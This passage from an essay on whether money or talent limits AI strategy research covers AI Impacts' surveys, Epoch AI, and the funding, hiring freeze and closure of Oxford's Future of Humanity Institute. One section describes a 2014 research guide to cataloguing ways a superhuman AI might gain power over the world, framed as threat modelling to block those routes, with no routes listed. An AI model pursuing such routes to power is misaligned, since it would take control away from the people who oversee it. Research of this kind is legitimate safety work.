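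A later workshop followed a similar path more quickly. In October 2024 Convergence, an AI governance research group, held a conference in Boston called Threshold 2030 on the economic effects of advanced AI, with FLI and the forecasting platform Metaculus as partners. According to the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, a 200-page report on the findings followed in February 2025, and the conference led to new collaborations. This is the organisers' own account, but it suggests that a workshop can lead to a substantial report within a few months if a team is ready to write it.

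### Cutting a question into tasks

An outsider who wants to help needs more than a one-line entry on a list. Shortly before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Grace and Muehlhauser wrote guides to individual projects for such people. One of them, Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* on "concrete AI paths to influence", asks the researcher to compile a list of the ways in which an AI that outperforms people at every cognitive job might gain power over the world. It divides the work into five steps:

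1. Collect ideas from a LessWrong thread on the subject, from fiction, from people who have thought about it, and by thinking.
2. Investigate how plausible each idea is and work out some of the details.
3. Check that none of the ideas would be dangerous to publish.
4. Organise them and summarise each one in an academic style, using an earlier paper by Bostrom as a model.
5. Discuss any general lessons.

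The guide also recommends someone who knows a broad range of computer science, AI and robotics. It names five journals that have published similar work and explains why their editors might be interested. Grace and Muehlhauser warned that they had no strong reason to think their methods were the best.

A capable computer scientist with no background in existential risk could do much of this. A research assistant could do most of steps 1 and 4. Step 2 needs technical knowledge, which the computer scientist has. Step 3 is harder to hand over, because a newcomer may not know which ideas are already common knowledge and which would help somebody do harm. Step 5 is hard to specify, and the guide gives it a single line. The only person the guide recommends talking to is Bostrom, whose time was about as scarce as anyone's in the field.

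The guide is a small piece of disentanglement research. Two specialists had to turn a vague worry about AI taking power into a question that someone else could answer, and explain why the answer would be useful. They thought it would help people block particular routes to power, and that concrete scenarios would make others take the risk more seriously. If one guide can give an outsider several months of work, writing it is an efficient use of specialists' time, but someone still has to recruit and pay the outsider.

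### Grace's report on algorithms

In 2013, Muehlhauser held up Grace's report for MIRI, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), as a model of data collection. Grace gathered records of how fast algorithms had improved in areas including chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. MIRI wanted the data to help answer the strategic question of how fast an AI might improve once it could work on its own software.

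Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware in the areas she examined. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, over four decades. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Most of the improvement was incremental and looked fairly smooth from year to year.

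Grace designed and wrote the report. She thanked two people for collecting and collating information, and another 25 for pointing her to useful sources or helping her interpret them. The 25 included developers of Go programs and leading researchers on satisfiability, the problem of whether any set of true and false values can make a logical formula true. She also thanked Christiano and Muehlhauser for ideas and feedback. An assistant on an ordinary wage could do the collecting, and the outside experts apparently answered her questions without pay.

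Deciding what to measure would have been harder to delegate. As a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating grows linearly. Grace pointed out that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. Anyone who wants to know whether AI would improve itself faster and faster therefore has to decide which measure is relevant, and the data can't determine which one. Grace suggested using the same measure for the output as for the input.

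Grace called the report "a collection of first glances" and left plenty for others to do. She had used three of the seven satisfiability competitions with published data. She suggested that researchers could obtain more old algorithms and run them on modern computers themselves, which would give more reliable data and help separate the effect of software from that of hardware. She also had little information about how many people had worked on each problem, which is needed to estimate how much progress a year of research produces. According to a note on the AI Impacts wiki, nobody had updated the findings since 2013, and machine learning in particular had sped up by 2017. Machine learning was probably the most important of the six areas for a question about AI.

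Outsiders did some of the remaining work. Thompson and Sherry, who worked at MIT, used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022), which they described as the first comprehensive analysis of the subject. They cited Grace's figures on satisfiability and factoring as earlier research. So a specialist's first look can lead to a much larger study by people in another field, but in this case it took eight or nine years.

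### A part-time researcher for fourteen months

In July 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced two grants. FHI gave AI Impacts $8,700 for work until September, and FLI gave it $49,310 for the following year. Together the grants came to about $4,000 a month, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

For that price, a donor got someone who already understood the questions. In the first half of 2015, before the announcement, the AI Impacts blog covered what computer hardware as powerful as a human brain might cost, a new way of comparing brains with computers, and why nuclear weapons were such a sudden jump in explosive power. Grace also examined a collection of predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. MIRI had compiled it a couple of years earlier, so in this case the data already existed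 but still needed someone to analyse it.

Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles records of grants, lists seven further grants to AI Impacts between December 2016 and August 2023, worth about $1.76 million. The annual amounts rose steeply at the end of that period, with the August 2023 grants totalling $965,000, compared with $32,000 in 2016. These grants are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Christiano's worry, at least for an organisation that specialises in gathering evidence.

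### Paying AI researchers for their opinions

AI Impacts' best-known use of this money is a series of surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI venues, about when they expect various milestones and how good or bad they expect the results to be. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They first offered $50 each, or an equivalent gift to charity, to 5 per cent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 per cent. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the $50 to everyone. About 15 per cent of the researchers whose addresses worked took part.

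If all 2,778 respondents had accepted the reward, the payments would have totalled $139,000. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records a grant of $345,000 for the survey, or $124 for each response. That left at least $206,000 for other costs. The team had to find the addresses, send announcements and reminders, test the questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and send money to people in many countries with different banking systems, and very little of that work requires an AI strategist.

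Paying respondents $50 each brought in many answers, but paying more might not have helped. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the response rate was too low to rule out a serious bias, and suggested offering $100 each to a smaller sample. The survey team replied that they had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, the response rate had fallen. The critic found this hard to believe.

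In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys that it had been easy to find funding for them. She had not yet published the results of the 2024 survey, which have since come out. The delay can have many causes, but it suggests that the team's own time was scarcer than its money.

The answers are also hard to use without expert help. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked instead about every *occupation* gave a date of 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues did not know why the answers were about 70 years apart. The form of the question also affected the answers. People asked to name a year for a given probability put the first of these milestones 17 years away, and people asked to give a probability for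 a given year put it 34 years away.

Treating any one of these numbers as the opinion of AI researchers is misleading. The respondents know a lot about AI but have no special skill in forecasting, so someone has to decide how much weight their dates deserve. Grace herself considered the answers rough estimates and a reason to do more dedicated analysis. Money can also be spent on tournaments that reward accurate forecasters.

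### Epoch AI

Epoch AI shows how far data collection can grow. It is a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, such as the computing power used to train models, and publishes the results. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists these grants from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy:

| Year | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $7.1 million |
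| 2024 | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $8.6 million |
| 2026, to October | $26.1 million |

The total is $47.8 million. The largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is nearly 400 times the combined value of the two grants that kept AI Impacts going in 2015. The dates show when grants were awarded, and the amounts are not annual budgets. The largest grant may well have to last several years. Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had published over a hundred outputs in 2025 and raised more than $10 million that year.

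Besides taking donations, Epoch has done paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, investment firms and the British government, and it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. AI Impacts had no such customers in 2015. Many people will pay to know how many data centres there are, and someone from statistics, economics or software can learn to count them, but a strategist who asks whether human investors could keep their wealth in a world of competing AIs has very few potential buyers.

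However, much of what Epoch produces is not AI strategy research. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for the world, the organisation is neutral on the question, and it accepts that some of its projects may speed up AI. Its growth is strong evidence that money can buy good data about AI, but weaker evidence that money can buy strategy research.

The data also depends partly on expert judgement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, relies on Epoch's list of notable models and warns that the list is not a census, because people at Epoch choose the models by criteria such as historical significance. AI systems may eventually take over part of this work, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models had met Epoch's standard for an employee on its own tasks.

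### Whether the data changed anyone's mind

It is much easier to count reports and respondents than to find a decision that would have gone differently without them.

Grace's 2013 report contributed to at least one important judgement, a later forecast of when AI would transform the world. The forecaster needed to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power required for a given result. She started from Christiano's summary of Grace's figures and a study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress than either implied, because a transformative AI might need advances on several separate problems. She wrote that there was massive room for judgement in this adjustment and expected many readers to change it. Using Grace's data in the forecast therefore took the work of two specialists, Christiano to summarise it and the forecaster to adjust the estimate.

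The main effect of the surveys was to undermine the common claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. The median respondent in 2023 gave at least a 5 per cent chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts got the same median from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI, so the result does not depend on a few worried enthusiasts. But because many of the 5 per cent estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject, they are poor evidence about the size of the risk, even though they show opinion in the field well.

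Funders, at least, still thought data was worth paying for. Muehlhauser later worked at Open Philanthropy, and Longterm Wiki names him as the investigator of a $550,688 grant to MIT in November 2020 for research on AI trends and impacts. He had believed in this kind of spending since 2013, so the grant is better evidence that money could buy such work than that the work proved useful.

Governments are the decision-makers most likely to use the data. Epoch AI has advised the EU's AI Office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although neither engagement proves that a policy changed. Epoch illustrates the help it can offer with the example of a rule covering any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It might estimate how many developers the rule would cover, and point out that the threshold will have to rise if the government wants to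 keep that number small. It doesn't recommend whether the number should be small, which requires judging how dangerous the models just below the threshold are and how developers would respond to the rule.

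## Paying for more research time at existing institutes

Muehlhauser's 2013 list also included more researcher-hours at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). An institute with more money can create new posts or extend expiring contracts. It can also let its researchers spend less time fundraising, or hire assistants and operations staff to take over chores such as planning events.

Donors need more researchers only if they fund new posts. Suppose an institute has five researchers who each spend a fifth of their time applying for grants and doing work that matters only to the funder. If a donor gives them enough unrestricted money to stop, the institute gains the research time of one full-time specialist without having to find or train anyone. If Christiano was right that specialists were scarce, donors should have paid to free up this time first. The gains soon run out, though, because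 an institute can recover only the time its researchers were spending on this other work.

FHI's history shows how much each kind of spending can achieve. Anders Sandberg, who joined the institute in 2006, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He gives the institute's income and staff numbers in some detail, and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

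### FHI while money was short

FHI opened at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who paid for research on the future across the university. In its early years it had only three researchers besides Bostrom, its director. Sandberg calls this a funding-constrained period, in which staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. He quotes FHI's complaint that it had too little unrestricted money and had to chase academic grants, and that private donors might then hold the less relevant work against it.

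FHI still had this problem when Muehlhauser made his list. In 2013 the reinsurance company Amlin began paying it to study whether insurers who relied on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg, who worked on the project, thought it useful but not a natural fit for FHI. Amlin paid £0.9 million, about a fifth of FHI's income up to 2016. A donor who replaced that money could have bought time from researchers FHI already employed, much as Muehlhauser said.

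FHI's income rose sharply after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Sandberg gives these figures for its main sources:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
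| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | up to £13.3 million |

FHI grew to around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, not counting interns and visitors. This is good evidence for Muehlhauser's view, because people filled the posts once donors paid for them. But the total overstates the growth in AI strategy research. Although FHI's largest team, under Allan Dafoe, worked on AI governance, other staff studied biosecurity or population ethics, or ran the institute.

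Sandberg also recalls that FHI's vacancies attracted great interest, but that many candidates seemed too focused on narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their work to anyone else's. FHI responded in 2018 with a programme that gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. So even a famous institute with money and plenty of applicants had to train some of the researchers it wanted.

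### Reserves and short contracts

In 2017 FHI was receiving and spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI planned to put £1 million of that year's £1.6 million grant into its reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff.

Holding money in reserve can buy research time. With a year's spending in hand, FHI could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded. It could also keep a researcher whose grant ended a few months before the next one began. A few months' salary then keeps a specialist in the field who would otherwise have left. Sandberg concluded from FHI's experience that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than large sums.

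However, FHI did not want everyone to stay. It offered contracts of two or three years because it wanted to take chances on people who might not work out, and firing people at Oxford was, in Sandberg's words, "basically impossible". He guesses that FHI offered an extension to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. At that rate, an institute that wants three long-term researchers has to hire about ten. The other seven still do a few years' work and may continue it elsewhere, but recruiting and supervising them takes senior staff time that a salary budget doesn't show.

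### Who supervises the new researchers

In 2017, Open Philanthropy doubted that FHI could use much more money as well as it used its existing funding. It thought that a substantial share of FHI's most important work came from Bostrom, whose own research was already funded. Junior researchers worked with little attention from a senior colleague, and more guidance might have helped them choose better projects or carry them out better. The foundation therefore warned that the impact of extra money "may scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the budget might produce much less than double the value.

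Suppose a senior researcher works 40 hours a week and each junior needs five hours of guidance. Eight juniors would take up the whole week, so a ninth would have to work alone or take guidance away from the others. Even the first junior is worth hiring only if they do more good with five hours of guidance than the senior researcher would have done in that time. That standard is hard to meet if the funder values the senior researcher's work more than anyone else's. Open Philanthropy understood that Bostrom had deliberately chosen how to divide his attention, and did not think his choice was necessarily unreasonable.

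Bostrom protected his time strictly. Tanya Singh held senior operations roles at FHI for five years and was at times his executive assistant, but she knocked on his door only seven or eight times, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put too little effort into communicating with staff. Sandberg also thinks FHI partly failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew.

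Cotton-Barratt's programme gave some juniors a senior researcher to lead them, but Oxford's rules made it hard to pay for more such supervisors. Sandberg says that FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people from outside philosophy. New recruits also had to fit the university's pay scale, so FHI could not simply offer a higher salary to attract an experienced research manager.

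### When Oxford stopped FHI from hiring

The terms of the 2018 award suggest that Open Philanthropy expected recruitment to limit what FHI could spend. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced £6 million up front, with further money earmarked for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), with figures last updated in January 2021, reports that the foundation had committed $12.25 million by then and that the remainder still depended on successful hiring.

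By then the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could hardly hire. Its closing statement says that the faculty imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it eased occasionally after negotiation. A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Sandberg blames both the freeze and a shortage of faculty administrators to process appointments.

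Small payments were slow too. FHI's staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. A donor also offered to pay for expanding a COVID-19 forecasting project, led by FHI's Jan Kulveit, to cover the whole world. The university would have found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers with it, so the expansion did not happen.

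Funders continued to support FHI. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career researchers, through the university. It also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration, through the charity Effective Ventures. In December 2022 a further £1.5 million went towards Oxford offices that FHI shared with other organisations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Yet by June 2022, when Singh left, FHI's headcount had fallen back to what it was when she arrived in 2017.

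Christiano and Muehlhauser disagreed about money and people, but FHI lacked permission to hire. The number of researchers an institute can add in a year is the smallest of four numbers: how many it can pay, how many suitable people apply, how many its senior staff can supervise and how many its host will let it appoint. If those numbers are ten, six, five and zero, another million pounds adds nobody. In 2021 FHI would have gained far more from permission to fill a post it could already afford than from another donation.

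Donors cannot easily persuade a university to give an institute more autonomy. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more, and FHI staff told Ough that this did not go down well. Leaving the university worked better for Dafoe's team, which left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says GovAI has had great success. The rest of FHI considered moving to the physics faculty, appointing a separate chief executive, or leaving Oxford too, but staff valued the connection with the university.

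### Why FHI closed

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has not given that reason in its own statements. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and decided to close FHI after doing so. A spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers, according to the student newspaper Cherwell's article *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, whose headline quotes a critic of the institute.

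FHI's staff mostly blamed the faculty, but others blamed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some offences were trivial. FHI once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills. But FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of FHI's staff were not philosophers. Sandberg accepts that FHI invested too little in university politics and sometimes misjudged how the rest of Oxford would take its messages.

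In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the apology, so the email can't explain it.

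FHI's difficulties had so many possible causes that its history cannot show how often a university will stop a well-funded institute from growing. Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, now gives little evidence about whether FHI would have survived if it had dealt with the faculty more politely. Ough pointed out in late 2024 that the Global Priorities Institute had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, but it closed at the end of July 2025, possibly for quite different reasons from FHI's.

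The FHI case also can't show how much research the world lost, because some of the people who left carried on with similar work elsewhere. For example, Toby Ord now studies AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and GovAI kept a whole team together. The need for administrative permission limited FHI much more than it limited the field, since donors could pay the same people somewhere else. The case is strongest as a warning that a grant conditional on hiring is worth little to an institute whose host won't let it hire.

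### Buying help from outside the university

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity founded in 2017 by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, pays for help that university groups struggle to buy through their own administrations. It first supported the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI works mainly on technical safety, but strategy researchers have the same trouble getting help with tasks such as fixing a website.

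CHAI's first conference fell outside the working hours of the university's staff, who could not help at short notice, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer. Smitha Milli, a student researcher, had built the centre's website and maintained it herself. Now she could email changes to the developer, who usually made them the same day, and spend the time learning about AI safety.

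In its grant proposal, BERI (2017) asked for $403,890 for a year and a half, with $241,400 for CHAI's contractors and $162,490 for BERI's own operations. It hoped to hire a machine-learning engineer, an illustrator and a typesetter for papers, among others, and to try people out for about two months before giving them larger projects. BERI wanted the money at once because it could not recruit good contractors without promising them at least a year of work. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a grant for the full amount in July 2017, on the grounds that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on support.

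In January 2022, BERI surveyed people it had helped about what difference it had made, and 28 of the 58 it contacted replied. On average, they thought 35 per cent of the projects BERI helped would not have happened otherwise, and another 54 per cent would have gone more slowly or taken more of their own effort. One respondent's only complaint was that BERI didn't offer more. The averages may be too high, because BERI mostly contacted recent users, and people who like a free service are more likely to answer. Even if the true share of projects that depended on BERI is half as large, it is still high for help with hiring, payments and purchasing.

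BERI's expenses grew from $2.4 million in 2021 to $7.0 million in 2023, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Grantable's summary of its tax filings. Its core staff grew only from one person to two in 2023, and by early 2024 it was working with 37 university groups (BERI, 2024). Many more employees and contractors work inside those groups but do not run BERI itself. *BERI is Hiring*, an advertisement for a new deputy director, reports that the outgoing deputy spent 35 per cent of her time directly supporting university groups, on tasks such as running hiring rounds and processing reimbursements. Two people can evidently support a lot of researchers, but their time also limits how much help money can buy.

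BERI has done some of this for governance researchers. Open Philanthropy also lists a $35,000 grant through BERI for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An outside charity like BERI can quickly hire a contractor or pay for a flight, but it cannot create a university post or lift a hiring freeze. It would therefore have saved FHI's researchers some time without solving the problem that shrank the institute.

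### Institutes that said they lacked money

In late 2020, around the time FHI lost the right to spend money it already had, a representative of FLI said his organisation was quite short of money. The US Congress had just told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a framework for managing AI risks. FLI wanted to connect technical researchers with that effort and expected important policy research to follow, but it had few resources for either. The representative called the idea that money does not limit AI safety "incorrect and potentially dangerous".

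Like Muehlhauser in 2013, he was speaking for an organisation that would benefit if donors agreed with him. But he named a specific project with a deadline that FLI did not control, which makes his claim more credible than a general appeal for funds. His example also shows why one answer for the whole field can mislead. A donor who looked at FHI's unspent grant would have concluded that strategy research could not absorb more money, even though FLI had a project that needed funding.

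Funders later paid for similar work. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks 2024* (2024) records a $713,000 grant through BERI to develop risk-management frameworks and analyse AI standards, following one in April 2022. Another grant supported related work at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The two rounds of funding suggest that researchers were available for at least this part of AI governance once somebody paid them, although they may not have been the people FLI had in mind.

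Independent institutes can also grow without a university's permission, but they still need people to run them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described itself as entering its "next phase of growth" in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. IAPS promoted Marron, who had joined in October 2024 as director of policy and engagement, to executive director and announced other leadership changes at the same time. Such growth doesn't rule out a shortage of money or managers.

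## Scarce research skills and whether money can train them

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (September 2017), Carrick Flynn called the talent he had seen in the EA movement "astounding and humbling", but warned that the field could not yet use the large majority of would-be AI strategists because it was short of one unusual skill. Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at FHI, which was growing at the time, and did most of FHI's recruiting, though he wrote the piece for himself rather than for FHI.

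The skill was disentanglement research, a term Flynn made up for the post and 80,000 Hours adopted a year later. People need it in areas where nobody has agreed on the concepts, the questions or the methods, and Flynn's model of someone good at it was Bostrom. Flynn had tried it and failed, and had watched people he considered much more capable struggle too. He came to see it as a separate aptitude, like an aptitude for languages, that did not necessarily go with other talents. He could recognise good disentanglement research once it was finished, but the only sign he knew of that someone would be good at it was that they had done it before.

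Flynn thought that nearly everyone else in the field was waiting for disentanglement research. Once it had clarified the questions, researchers could answer them and recommend policies for officials and campaigners to act on. He therefore thought a single advance could create work for dozens or hundreds of people. In 2017 he did not think anyone knew whether governments should loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He considered only three or four recommendations safe to make, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races. Bad laws are hard to reverse, so he wanted most other campaigning to wait.

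If Flynn was right, another disentangler would have been extremely valuable, but higher pay would have produced almost none. Even doubling the salary would have done little, because employers would not have known whom to offer it to. Flynn's claim goes further than Christiano's in 2013, which left open that better recruiting might end the shortage. Flynn thought that most of the very able people who were already willing to do the work still couldn't do it.

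But his claim covers only part of strategy work. He also wanted people who knew about Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting, economics or law, and FHI alone had four operations jobs to fill. Universities train many people in those subjects, and other employers hire them at known wages, so money should be able to attract some of them.

### A missing taxonomy of AI scenarios

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave the clearest example of a question that needs disentangling. He asked how AI might plausibly develop, and how the right policies differ between those paths. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the Industrial Revolution, or it might jump suddenly from roughly its 2017 level to beyond human ability at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought the most likely path did not look much like either. Hanson, Yudkowsky and the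 engineer Eric Drexler had each emphasised a different vision, but they had found it hard to explain to one another exactly what they meant, and terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were too vague.

With a good taxonomy, people could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. For example (this one is not Garfinkel's), a treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI could work well if progress is gradual and each step needs a bigger data centre than the last, but it would do little if a small team could make a sudden breakthrough on ordinary hardware. Two people who disagree about the treaty may be imagining different futures, and without a taxonomy they may never notice.

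Much of the work in such a project is easy to delegate. An assistant could collect every scenario in the literature, as in Grace and Muehlhauser's project guide. But scenarios differ in speed, number of developers, hardware ownership and dozens of other ways, and most of these distinctions would be useless for policy. Somebody has to pick the few that matter, and collecting more scenarios doesn't help with that.

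Flynn's comparisons suggest that people who can do this exist outside AI strategy. When a reader asked which discipline came closest, he said analytic philosophy, when done really well. He thought mathematicians and theoretical physicists often did something similar, and he gave Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics as examples. If other fields produce even a few such people in each generation, there are considerably more of them than there were people working on AI strategy in 2017. Part of the shortage would then be that few of them had heard of the problem and wanted to work on it.

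Some readers of Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was so central. He explained in an endnote that they disagreed with him about how many concrete, well-defined questions were left and how much answering them would help. This disagreement matters to a funder, who could pay ordinary researchers to start work straight away if plenty of such questions were left.

Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". He gives no reason in any of the comments on his forum account, carrickflynn, and a reader who asked for an update three years later got no answer in the thread. He may have changed his mind about the skill, or he may just have thought the career advice was out of date. Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, a short biography, lists him as a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET does concrete policy research, some of which he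 had thought would have to wait, so his move there is consistent with a change of mind but doesn't prove one. Other people kept using his term. EA Forum's *disentanglement research*, an encyclopaedia entry, still defines it in his words and lists related posts from 2019 and 2022.

### Replies to Flynn

One reader of the post argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people understand such complex organisations by dealing with them. The reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, predicted that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it would produce nonsense that someone with years in medicine could refute in minutes. This objection is convincing for a question like how a ministry would respond to a warning from an AI company. It is less convincing for Garfinkel's question, because nobody has lived through the arrival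 of advanced AI. Where the objection does hold, the shortage is easier to fix with money, because many former officials and executives can be hired at a market wage.

Another reader wondered why the movement was training its own members when it could ask experts who already had the knowledge. They proposed sponsoring several independent teams, each with a deep-learning expert, an investor, a game theorist, a historian and so on, and seeing whether the teams agreed on anything. Agreement between separate teams is better evidence than agreement within one meeting, where people tend to converge on the same ideas. It would also be fairly cheap, since five teams of six people, at $10,000 a person for two weeks, would cost $300,000 in fees. The hard part is choosing what to ask them. At the 2015 workshop in Berkeley, most of the concrete projects came from the organisers' preparation, and the teams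 would probably need the same kind of help. But if Flynn was right that good disentanglement is easy to recognise afterwards, the funder could give several teams a vague question and keep the best answer.

The advice to wait also met resistance. klevanoff, a forum user who claimed an inside view of policymaking, pointed out that other people would make AI policy whether or not the strategists had finished thinking. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. klevanoff argued that people who speak early gain influence and frame the debate, and that early mistakes are useful lessons if they can be reversed. These points don't address Flynn's claim about the rare skill. But klevanoff also noted that once a proposal is public, supporters and critics improve it. If that is right, a funder can help clarify some of the strategic questions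 by hiring ordinary policy researchers.

Flynn's low count of safe recommendations still looked about right more than two years later. In January 2020, in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, a reader asked O'Keefe (2020) what he would tell the US president or an influential member of Congress about AI safety. The reader mentioned a recent claim that the AI safety community had no actionable advice to give a president. O'Keefe offered one idea, to relax antitrust law for companies that cooperate on AI safety. He said he had not thought about the question much and was focusing on research and industry, so his answer is only weak evidence about what the whole field knew.

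The most practical reply dealt with Flynn's belief that nobody could spot a disentangler in advance. A reader suggested asking Bostrom to design a test, such as a one- or two-page essay on a vague question, and expected marking to be quick because most answers would fail within a paragraph or two. Suppose that 500 people each receive $300 for an afternoon's essay, and that a specialist spends ten minutes marking each one. The essays cost $150,000 and marking takes about 83 hours. If one person in a hundred has the skill and the test finds them all, the field gets five disentanglers, at an average of $30,000 and about 17 hours of marking per person found.

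A real test would miss some people who have the skill, and an afternoon may be too short to show what Bostrom did over years. But the suggestion reveals a gap in Flynn's argument. If past success is the only sign of the skill, the number of known disentanglers depends on how many people have had time to try. Flynn advised anyone unsure of their ability to find a "sticky" problem, work on it and send in the result, but he didn't offer to pay for the attempt. The skill could therefore seem rare partly because too little money is available for attempts that might fail.

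### A model in which the work gets easier

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson set out a general model based on a similar view of the field in *A case for strategy research* (2019). They defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", and applied it to existential risks of all kinds. It follows research on values, which sets the goal, and precedes research on tactics, which works out how to carry out the plan. For example, a strategist might conclude that reducing competition between AI developers is worthwhile, and a tactical researcher would then ask how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other on AI.

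They proposed that the total value of each kind of research follows an S-curve over time. Progress is slow at first because somebody has to disentangle the questions, which can't be done quickly. It then speeds up, since each good piece of research raises several new questions and researchers get better at telling which projects are worthwhile. Once the big questions have been answered or have proved intractable, an extra researcher does more good by working on tactics. In 2019 they thought the field was still immature and that strategy research should have priority.

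Grants at the bottom of this curve will disappoint a donor who judges them by their results a year later. But if every donor waits for well-defined projects, nobody funds the slow work of defining them.

The curve is only a sketch, because Rozendal and colleagues had no data on how the value of research had grown. Two of their main sources for the field's uncertainty were Flynn's post and Bostrom's book, so the article added little independent evidence. They also had an interest in the conclusion, because the article explained why they had founded Convergence, the group that later ran the Threshold 2030 conference. But the model can be checked. If the field was moving up the curve, a few more years of work should have given funders many more clear questions to pay people to answer.

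### Muehlhauser as a funder

Muehlhauser was in a good position to check. He had gone from raising money at MIRI to giving it away at Open Philanthropy, where he led the grantmaking on AI governance. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that since about 2015 the foundation had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money in this area as fast as it wanted to. He gave three reasons:

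- Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and even fewer of them had the skills and interests for AI governance.
- Nobody knew which intermediate goals, such as a particular law or treaty, would make a good outcome more likely.
- It was hard to define research projects that would settle this question if the researchers did not approach them as longtermists.

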